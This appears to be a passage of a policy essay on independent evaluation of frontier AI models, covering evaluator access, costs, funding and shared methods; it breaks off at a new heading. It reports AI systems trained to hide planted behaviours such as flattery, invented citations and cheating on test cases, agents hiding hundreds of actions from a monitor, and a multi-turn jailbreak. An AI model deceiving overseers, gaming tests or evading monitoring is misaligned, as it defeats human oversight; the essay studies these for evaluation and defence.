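An evaluator with excellent access may still have too little time to use it. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. With more time, evaluators can write tests for each model and fix their mistakes, as Singapore did when it corrected its maths score. Starting earlier also helps. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 received early versions as well as the final release candidates.

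Computing power also limits what evaluators can test. If a developer restricts how many prompts an evaluator can send, the evaluator may get too few results for a reliable estimate. Model weights are of little use to an evaluator who can't afford to run the model.

Employees can point evaluators to problems the evaluators wouldn't have thought to look for. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots".

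Evaluators may not be allowed to publish everything they are allowed to see. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine the system that monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found, among other flaws, a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. Nobody could have checked the monitoring system properly with access to the model alone.

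OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The public therefore learned less from this work than from some evaluations with much more limited access.

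Developers impose such restrictions partly because they have a legitimate worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. METR, for example, has staff working inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk, for example by letting evaluators examine a model's internals through a controlled interface without giving them the weights. Other industries use supervised reading rooms and temporary accounts. However, such measures take staff time and could delay a release.

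### Searching for planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether better tools and deeper access help an evaluator find hidden behaviour. The researchers trained 56 copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using a tougher method for half of them.

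An AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an LLM judge counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
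| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without a helper | about 35% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was a second language model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. It accounted for nearly all the improvement, since the same three tools did not help an agent that had to think of its own prompts. Without a helper, the agent never used text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

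The three best tools count as black-box because they need only text input and output. But they require more access than an ordinary chat window provides, so an evaluator would need the developer's permission to use them on a closed model.

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against admissions. On the models with the tougher training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

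Results for individual behaviours vary more. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the agent discovered this in only one of 16 runs by chatting with the model. The agent succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into labelled features, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools that had a helper. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. No white-box tool helped the agent discover this, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

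More information can make an investigator worse. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with no extra tool. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but didn't use it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked out a feature about the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

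Petri still helped the agent find things it missed with ordinary chat. Across the four versions of a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong, the agent succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without it. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 with Petri and 60 without. If each success rate is treated as the same for all four versions, two separate runs without Petri would both fail about 27% of the time, averaged over the two behaviours. For one run with Petri and one without, the average is about 15%. The contrast between these behaviours is unusually strong, but it illustrates how a worse tool can still make a better second evaluator.

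Most of the AuditBench team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and a developer might welcome evidence that outsiders don't need to see inside its models. But the models, agent and test software are public, so others can check the results. The method of planting behaviours probably didn't disadvantage white-box tools, because such narrow training tends to leave readable traces inside a model. Those traces may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

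A bigger reason for caution is that the investigator was a small AI model working alone. A skilled person with several weeks might learn much more from the same internals, and Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may too. They cite an earlier exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which human teams with black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. The scoring also didn't penalise false alarms. An agent could succeed with nine wrong guesses and one right one, but a real evaluator would have to investigate all ten.

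### Citing evidence from the wrong case

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) examined a different problem, whether an auditor can tell relevant internal evidence from irrelevant. The auditor, a small language model called Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote ten reports on each of 60 passages from AI laws and policies, using a different package of evidence for each report. Some packages contained readings from inside another small model, Gemma 2 2B. In one of these, Yoo swapped in the readings from a different passage without telling the auditor.

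Reports with the right internal evidence cited an average of 10.13 pieces of evidence, compared with 9.65 for reports with the wrong internal evidence. Human reviewers then scored the reports from 1 to 5.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text only | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 |
| Internal evidence only | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 |
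| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 |

Of the 60 reports written with the wrong internal evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. They were mostly right because the auditor could read the passage, but they cited irrelevant readings as support. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked the conclusions and counted the citations would have thought these reports were sound.

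The study provides little evidence about how useful white-box access is for finding weaknesses in models. The auditor was interpreting a text it already had, so readings from inside another model had little to add. Combining both kinds of evidence made reports more useful, but the combined package was also the largest, with about 23 items compared with three in the notes on the text. The auditor was also much weaker than the systems evaluators now use. But the shuffled control is worth copying. An evaluator who delegates analysis to AI agents could slip in some records from the wrong model and see whether the agents notice.

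More access doesn't always improve a judgement. In both experiments, extra evidence distracted an auditor that couldn't use it well. But extra records helped the Hugging Face investigators, who knew what was missing and had asked for it. This suggests that a developer should let evaluators request more evidence as they work, instead of deciding at the start everything they can see or handing over all its data at once.

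### What the standards require

The AI Evaluator Forum describes its standard, AEF-1, as a set of minimum operating conditions. Under the standard, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Tying access to the evaluation makes sense, since testing for jailbreaks requires less access than testing for hidden aims. But it leaves the evaluator to argue about what is sufficient with the developer, who controls the access.

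The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is similarly open. Developers that sign it must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Appropriate can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code doesn't spell out what any of these involve. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels:

- Best practice would mean black-box access and minimal information, perhaps for a minor update.
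- The state of the art would mean grey-box access and substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in abilities.
- More innovative practice would mean white-box access and comprehensive information, for example when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

This is their unofficial reading of the code, and they expect the standards to change. It also raises access to the model and information about it together, though one can increase without the other. In OpenAI's November agreements, several evaluators get a lot of outside-the-box information but apparently little access to the model's internals.

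Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, with four levels based on how far auditors have to trust what the company tells them. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the lowest level the best of current practice and say the top two are not yet feasible.

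### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Information about the main terms comes from the organisations' announcements, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and news reports.

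| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone could detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second study of monitoring planned | Whether OpenAI's own post-training alignment tests are good enough | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying models' internals |
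| Duration | Four months | Not known | Six weeks from early December | Not known |
| Staff approval | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to | Not known | OpenAI approves Transluce's team | Not known |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
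| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Six researchers from Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that the model's reasoning would reveal it. They can see relevant code, training data and training records, and can question intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can also withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. In early October, Apollo had said that evaluators needed persistent, deep access to check these four claims about scheming, but the access it received isn't persistent.

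Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) had argued in May that black-box tests were no longer enough for dangers such as deception. Yet the published terms let Apollo question models and read their training records, but don't mention access to their internals. The same seems true of METR and Transluce. Only Goodfire's role clearly involves studying internals, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI.

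METR's first study is the most open-ended. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of this kind, including any that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that METR can decide what to investigate and how. This freedom may be more useful for finding blind spots than permission to see more documents. But it applies to only one training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the study would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

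Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of what happens when an evaluator and a developer disagree about access. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take complaints to OpenAI executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. Transluce isn't accepting payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs.

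Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish its results on such models. If it found that one of OpenAI's tests missed deception in an internal model, the committee would learn about it, but the public might not. This is a large gap because OpenAI's agents have already caused serious incidents before release. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in 2027, including how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

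Apollo also can't publish anything based on a conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. That is better than having to stay silent about redactions, as METR and Redwood had to in the summer, but readers still won't be able to judge the missing evidence.

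### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to take in evaluators with employee-level access, as Anthropic had already promised to do. The November agreements fall short of that. Transluce writes that its own access isn't comparable to "employee-like" access. Von Arx pointed out that no evaluator will be able to read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an ordinary employee could see colleagues' worries. If employees who aren't on the approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so employees with bad news may be unwilling to share it.

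Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that in a truly independent investigation OpenAI would not decide so much of what assessors examine or set different terms for each of them. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was glad OpenAI had voluntarily chosen four credible organisations but agreed that it hadn't kept Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

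OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and could get official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the claims they were checking.

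That is a reasonable defence of starting with a pilot, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the promise. The lack of standards also doesn't explain the limits very well, because METR had set out in October what it thought an evaluator needed, including access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

The critics include people who had worked on the programme's forerunner. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After they were fired, the three said they feared OpenAI was retreating from embedded evaluation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Korbak later called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI says it is expanding outside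 access. The November terms support Korbak's claim that the access is narrower than Altman promised, but neither the terms nor the timing of the dismissals shows why OpenAI fired the three.

Anthropic seems to have moved faster on its own promise. It brought in METR's team in October and can demand redactions only in narrow categories. OpenAI's categories are broader, since "other non-public information" could cover almost anything a company hasn't announced. But a limit on redactions doesn't show that the METR team can see what an Anthropic employee sees. Judging whether Anthropic has kept its promise would require knowing what the team asked for and didn't get. Transluce plans to publish that kind of record about OpenAI.

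### Separate questions and no cross-checks

OpenAI has given each of the four organisations a different job, which is a sensible way to look in more places. It hopes this access will help the assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro.

A few assessors can find far more weaknesses by dividing the work. Suppose each of four areas has 25 weaknesses, and each assessor misses 10% of the easier half and 70% of the harder half, as in the earlier example. If four assessors take one area each, together they will find about 60 of the 100 weaknesses. If all four study the same area, they will find 22 of its 25 weaknesses but none of the 75 elsewhere.

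The drawback of giving assessors separate areas is that their findings don't overlap, so nobody can use capture-recapture to estimate how many weaknesses they missed. If Transluce reports that OpenAI's alignment tests are sound, no second team will have examined those tests. If Apollo reports a worrying pattern in the training data, OpenAI's own staff may be the only other people who can check it.

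The differing terms make comparison even harder. If METR found ten serious problems and Apollo found one, METR might have had better methods, more freedom to choose its targets, fewer redactions or an area with more problems to find. The counts alone wouldn't show which team was the better evaluator.

The jobs overlap in places. Apollo and METR will both study whether training produced misbehaviour and whether OpenAI could detect it, and Transluce will look at tests for deception. If the models and periods OpenAI agrees with Apollo include the large training run that METR is studying, both teams could examine some of the same records. OpenAI could arrange this with little extra work by giving two teams the same sample from that run and asking each for a separate list of problems. Each team could still spend most of its time on its own question, and comparing the lists would give a first rough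 idea of how much they miss.

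## What another evaluator costs and who pays

Comparing two teams that already work inside OpenAI would be cheap, but starting a new evaluation costs more. The evaluator needs experts, computing power and secure systems, and sometimes has to hire people to attempt the same tasks as the model. The developer's staff also have to help.

### The cost of one evaluation

For a review published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000 a year. At that maximum, three weeks of one person's time costs about $29,000. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete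 for staff with the companies it evaluates.

Marking answers can take more expert time than running the test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a mathematics project called First Proof, in which 30 referees reviewed 39 proofs that four AI systems wrote for ten problems. Two or three referees read each proof, for a total of at least 78 reviews. Testing a fifth system would mean finding referees again.

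Some tests also need people to do the same tasks as the model. METR can't calculate a time horizon without knowing how long each task takes a skilled person. For the HCAST tasks, Rein, Becker and colleagues (2025) collected 563 attempts by people, which took more than 1,500 hours in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is over $150,000. METR can reuse those times for each new model until the tasks become too easy. Having three people attempt each of 20 week-long replacement tasks would cost $240,000 at the same rate.

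Computing power can cost even more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model must write a proof or disproof that a computer program can check, so Epoch doesn't have to pay referees. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in a run that cost roughly $20,000, while four other models solved none.

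Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems and used over $220,000 of computing power. The successful attempts cost less than $6,000 in total, so nearly all the money was spent on failed ones. Epoch couldn't have avoided this, because nobody knew which problems Astra could solve. Evaluators looking for unknown weaknesses must also pay for searches that find nothing.

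Each successful attempt at the three extra problems cost more than $300, so the official limit would have cut it short. A spending limit can hide what a model can do, as in AISI's work on computing power.

These costs rise or fall depending on which models an evaluator tests. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But the cost of running the leading models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because those models were bigger and produced more text while reasoning.

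If that trend continued, a test that costs $1,000 on today's best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000 on next year's. The range is wide, and the programming data contain only 21 price points. An academic group could wait a year and test the same level of ability much more cheaply, but the developer might have replaced the model by then.

Security is harder to price. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a code name for it. Attackers still stole a METR key for using public models in 2026, and others later probed its systems for internal data. METR responded to the theft by hiring a consultant to check its findings, increasing monitoring and adding spending alerts to its keys (METR, 2026). Much of the cost of security is fixed, because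 a group that does one confidential evaluation a year needs almost the same protection as a group that does ten. This makes it harder for newcomers to start.

The developer's staff have to prepare models and records, answer questions and check reports for secrets. If ten employees each spent two days on this, one evaluation would take 20 working days of their time. Ten evaluations would take 200, or most of a working year for one person.

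The Hugging Face inquiry gives a rough idea of how these costs compare. Even if its three investigators had each worked five full weeks at METR's top advertised salary, their pay would have totaled about $145,000, much less than the $400,000 in credits they used for AI analysis.

### What the testing bodies have to spend

Britain's science department, DSIT, allocated £66 million to AISI for the 2025/26 financial year. DSIT says AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of that year. The cost per test can't be calculated from these figures, because AISI tested those models over several years and also does other research. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million in its 2024 spending instructions to set up the institute that later became CAISI. That figure predates most of the center's current testing.

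METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months (CNBC, 2026). These figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay the $71 million over several years. But METR clearly has much more money than it expected to need. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main programmes could use about $5 million in 2026.

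Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that had given Epoch $600,000 for computing power in July. Astra's attempts at the Erdős problems alone would use up more than a third of the $600,000.

More money won't necessarily produce many more evaluations. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire researchers even though it had raised substantial funding, according to Business Standard. METR had about 35 employees at the time. If funders all compete for the same few specialists, much of the extra money may go to higher salaries.

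### The value of a third evaluator

A funder deciding whether to pay for another evaluation should consider who has already tested the model. In the earlier example, a model has 100 weaknesses, and an evaluator of kind A misses each weakness in one half with probability 0.1 and each in the other half with probability 0.7. Two such evaluators together miss 25 weaknesses on average, 24.5 of them from the harder half.

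The table shows how many of those 25 a third evaluator would find. As before, the alternatives to another A are an evaluator with opposite strengths (missing 70% of the weaknesses that are easy for A to find and 10% of the hard ones) and one that is moderately different (missing 30% and 50%).

| Third evaluator | New weaknesses found | Value compared with another A |
|---|---|---|
| Another A | 7.8 | 1.0 |
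| Moderately different | 12.6 | 1.6 |
| Opposite strengths | 22.2 | 2.8 |

If the third A charges $200,000, each new weakness it finds costs about $26,000. At that rate, the evaluator with opposite strengths would be worth about $570,000.

Each of the three kinds would find 60 of the 100 weaknesses alone, so a buyer who compared only their past results would probably choose the cheapest.

The second evaluator with opposite strengths is worth much less than the first, because two As and one such evaluator together miss only 2.8 weaknesses. The second would find 2.3 of them, at about $87,000 each if it charged $200,000. A third A would instead find one, for about $190,000.

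Real evaluators may differ less than this. An evaluator with a new method may also have to build its tools and security systems first, which would offset some of the extra value. Still, a funder who gets three similar quotes should ask what each evaluator would test that the others wouldn't.

### The interests of those who pay

Some developers pay evaluators directly, as Anthropic does with Accenture's embedded evaluators. CNBC reports that Anthropic said it funds them because the work is important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

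LMArena compares models using public feedback and sells evaluations to OpenAI, Google and xAI, among others. In a press release about its latest funding round, LMArena (2026) reported annualised sales of more than $30 million from this business, less than four months after launching it. Its chief executive defended its evaluations by pointing to their open-source methods. Publishing the methods lets outsiders spot some kinds of bias, but LMArena still depends on customers whose models it compares.

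An evaluator may go easy on a developer to win repeat business. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare this risk with the one at credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency refused to give a bank's securities the top rating, the bank could go to another. An AI evaluator could please a client without lying, for example by testing a model in English but not in Swahili.

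A developer may want a tough private test so that it can fix faults before they become public. The conflict of interest is worse when the developer also wants a report that will reassure customers or regulators.

METR refuses fees from AI companies and donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It says independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate.

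METR does accept free use of developers' models. This is less tempting than cash because it can't pay salaries, but developers can stop providing it, and an evaluator may not be able to afford the same work at full price. If the cost of running leading models keeps rising, evaluators will depend more on this help, even if they never accept fees. METR also needs developers' permission to test unreleased models, which donors can't provide.

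Donations reduce dependence on developers but give donors influence over what evaluators study. A foundation worried about AI takeover may pay for tests of scheming but have little interest in whether a model gives bad advice in Swahili. An evaluator with one dominant donor may also hesitate to challenge that donor's views. METR's funders include several foundations and individual donors, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and small to support evaluation in the long run.

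Governments can pay for tests that no company or donor wants, but they have their own conflicts of interest. The British department that funds AISI also runs a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support the country's AI industry. A damaging report about a company could be awkward for that unit. In the United States, President Trump has signalled that he will mostly leave AI companies to police themselves, according to CNBC.

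Kalkar and colleagues also warn that political changes and salary caps can weaken a public body. An institute that can't pay close to METR's top salary may lose its best evaluators to METR or to the companies it tests. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that government oversight is needed because evaluators could otherwise rely on the big developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". His argument supports government licensing of evaluators, but it doesn't require taxpayers to fund them. Fathom helped draft the congressional bill that would create such licences.

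Evaluators often draw on more than one of these sources of money. METR receives donations from AISI and a small income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It therefore doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it does depend on some of the bodies that commission or carry out evaluations.

### Proposals for pooled funds

With a pooled fund, developers still pay for evaluations but someone else chooses the evaluators. In 2025 Koivula and Tlaie suggested that each leading company contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period.

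One proposal is for the Frontier Model Forum to start a fund for evaluators, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. The forum already has the right members, so it could do this quickly. But those members are the companies the evaluators would test. If contributions remained voluntary, companies could threaten to leave after a series of bad reports. Even without a threat, the fund's managers would know that a lenient evaluator was less likely to upset their contributors.

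Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay for evaluations. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees, assign evaluators and pay them. Companies and evaluators would have no role in governing the administrator. The fund would keep a reserve for incident response and for repeating earlier tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block spending from that reserve.

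American drug companies already work under a similar rule. Since 1992 they have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, without choosing who reviews them. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms, shows the weakness of a voluntary arrangement. Meta can't take back the initial $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

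The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, and committees independent of both review its research. Kalkar and colleagues suggest adding limited public money to an AI fund too, as long as the funders don't review the work.

Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote independent evaluation, so some of them could benefit from such a fund. Their argument against letting companies choose their own evaluators doesn't depend on who makes it, but the possible benefit is a reason for more caution about their views on how much evaluation the law should require.

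A pooled fund could still buy the wrong mixture of tests. An administrator who always hired the evaluator with the best overall record might assign three evaluators like A to the same model. Kalkar and colleagues propose reserving some money for new evaluators and new methods, which would help. The administrator could also publish what earlier evaluators had tested and invite bids to cover the rest.

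### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to be audited every year by an outside firm, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 473 factories either to keep this system or move to a new one.

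Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent technicians measured pollution again at a random sample of factories soon after the audits. In the second year, auditors could also earn more by reporting accurately. Technicians also repeated measurements at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare how honestly auditors reported under the two systems.

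Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a pollution limit. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to the researchers hiring more honest people.

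The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation in pollution readings. Most of the improvement came from the factories that had polluted the most. More honest reports seem to have led factories to pollute less, presumably because owners expected the regulator to act on them.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the central payment. Auditors may have become more honest because factories could no longer hire or dismiss them, because they expected someone to check their readings, or because they earned more for accuracy in the second year. Comparing the two years can't fully isolate the effect of the accuracy bonus, since auditors also had more experience of the checks by then.

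A larger experiment could have tested central payment and repeat measurements separately. But central payment would still be difficult to separate from independent assignment. If a factory could choose its auditor, the auditor would have a reason to please the factory even if the central pool paid, so central payment probably needs independent assignment to have much effect.

A fund for AI evaluations could copy all the measures used in Gujarat. If it paid a second evaluator to repeat one evaluation in five, its testing bill would rise by about 20%. The first evaluator wouldn't know which results the second would check, so it would have a reason to be careful with all of them. Checking would be harder than in Gujarat, though, because two competent evaluators can reach different conclusions about an AI model. The fund would have to avoid penalising the first evaluator for a real finding that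 the second couldn't reproduce.

The Gujarat auditors already knew how to measure pollution, so better incentives were enough to improve their reports. The same incentives would not by themselves lead an AI evaluator to test in Swahili.

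## Whether evaluators come to use the same methods

Even honest and well-paid evaluators will all miss the Swahili fault if they use the same English test. They can come to share a test without anyone intending it, because shared tools save money, developers give their testers the same advice, and governments want results they can compare.

Suppose five evaluators use the same software, which hides 10% of a model's weaknesses from them, and each evaluator misses 40% of the rest at random. Together they miss 10.9% of the weaknesses, nearly all because of the software. If each used different software that hid its own random 10%, together they would miss only 2.1%, though no evaluator would be better individually. If just one of the five switched to different software, together they would miss 5.7%.

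### Tools, judges and people in common

METR used to run its time-horizon tests on the Vivaria framework. It has since moved to Inspect, free software from the UK's AISI, as OpenAI explains in its playbook for outside evaluations. METR reported the change and retested models, which gave it a chance to notice any scores that depended on the software. Inspect runs tests but doesn't determine what they contain, so AISI and METR can still ask different questions. But they could also share a bug, or a default setting that neither thinks to change.

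Developers also influence the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent, and sends them advice on getting the best performance. It has good reason to, because GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness condensed the record of earlier work while keeping what mattered. If every evaluator used a harness without that feature, they would all underestimate the model's abilities.

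A common starting point can therefore remove a shared blind spot. But OpenAI's advice can only cover ways of using the model that OpenAI knows about, so evaluators who only follow it will learn little that the company couldn't have found itself. AISI's red-teamers went further with GPT-5.5, using Codex to build a harness that kept a jailbreak going from one message to the next, and it worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

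Sharing an LLM judge is riskier than sharing software because the judge determines which answers count as failures. In the joint test of agents in nine languages, both judges did worst in the same three languages. This suggests that a second judge may repeat the first one's mistakes, but it doesn't show how often.

Suppose one judge is wrong about 30% of responses and another about 35%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong about 10.5% of responses, and comparing their verdicts exposes about two-thirds of the first judge's errors. If their errors overlap as much as possible, both are wrong about 30%, and the comparison exposes none. The separate error rates are the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to count the responses that both judges got wrong. The institutes can do this because they collected verdicts from people and from both judges on the same tasks.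 Some of the overlap would come from responses that any judge would find hard, as Jo and colleagues found when they compared models' answers.

Evaluators may also think alike because they come from the same circles. Kalkar and colleagues say the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They cite a Center for Democracy & Technology analysis in which Miranda Bogen and colleagues warn of a "monoculture" with similar ideas about which AI risks matter. Both groups offer informed opinions, and neither counted how many people or ideas the evaluators share.

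The organisations do talk to one another. People from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI worked with Brundage and colleagues on a proposal for how auditors should operate, but they recommended that auditors choose their own methods. AISI also donates to METR, whose tests now run on AISI's software, though there is no sign that the donation came with a condition about software.

### The same names at several developers

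The table lists outside evaluators and investigators linked to four developers' models in public statements and reports from 2026. The list may be incomplete, because developers don't have to name everyone they use.

| Developer | Outside evaluators | Also connected with another of the four |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AISI, Apollo Research, Goodfire, Irregular, METR, Redwood Research, SecureBio, Transluce | AISI, Irregular, METR |
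| Anthropic | Accenture, AISI, Irregular, METR | AISI, Irregular, METR |
| Google | Irregular | Irregular |
| Meta | Irregular | Irregular |

Three of the nine organisations appear in more than one row, and Irregular appears in every row. The short rows for Google and Meta come from news about accidents during Irregular's tests, so they are weak evidence of how many evaluators the two companies use. The US institute is missing because its agreement with Google DeepMind doesn't show which models it tested. A longer period would also add overlaps, since Apollo tested an Anthropic model in 2025.

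Shared names are only indirect evidence of shared methods. METR, for example, set different tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and two different evaluators might use the same harness, judge and public dataset. To measure convergence properly, someone would have to compare what the evaluators ran.

The same few organisations also investigate accidents. OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and Redwood Research after the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Security Institute planned a METR review of its own July incident, and Anthropic was discussing one with METR after the accidents at Irregular. METR may be the best choice each time, but if it tends to overlook some kind of cause, all three investigations could miss that cause.

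### One contractor and four developers

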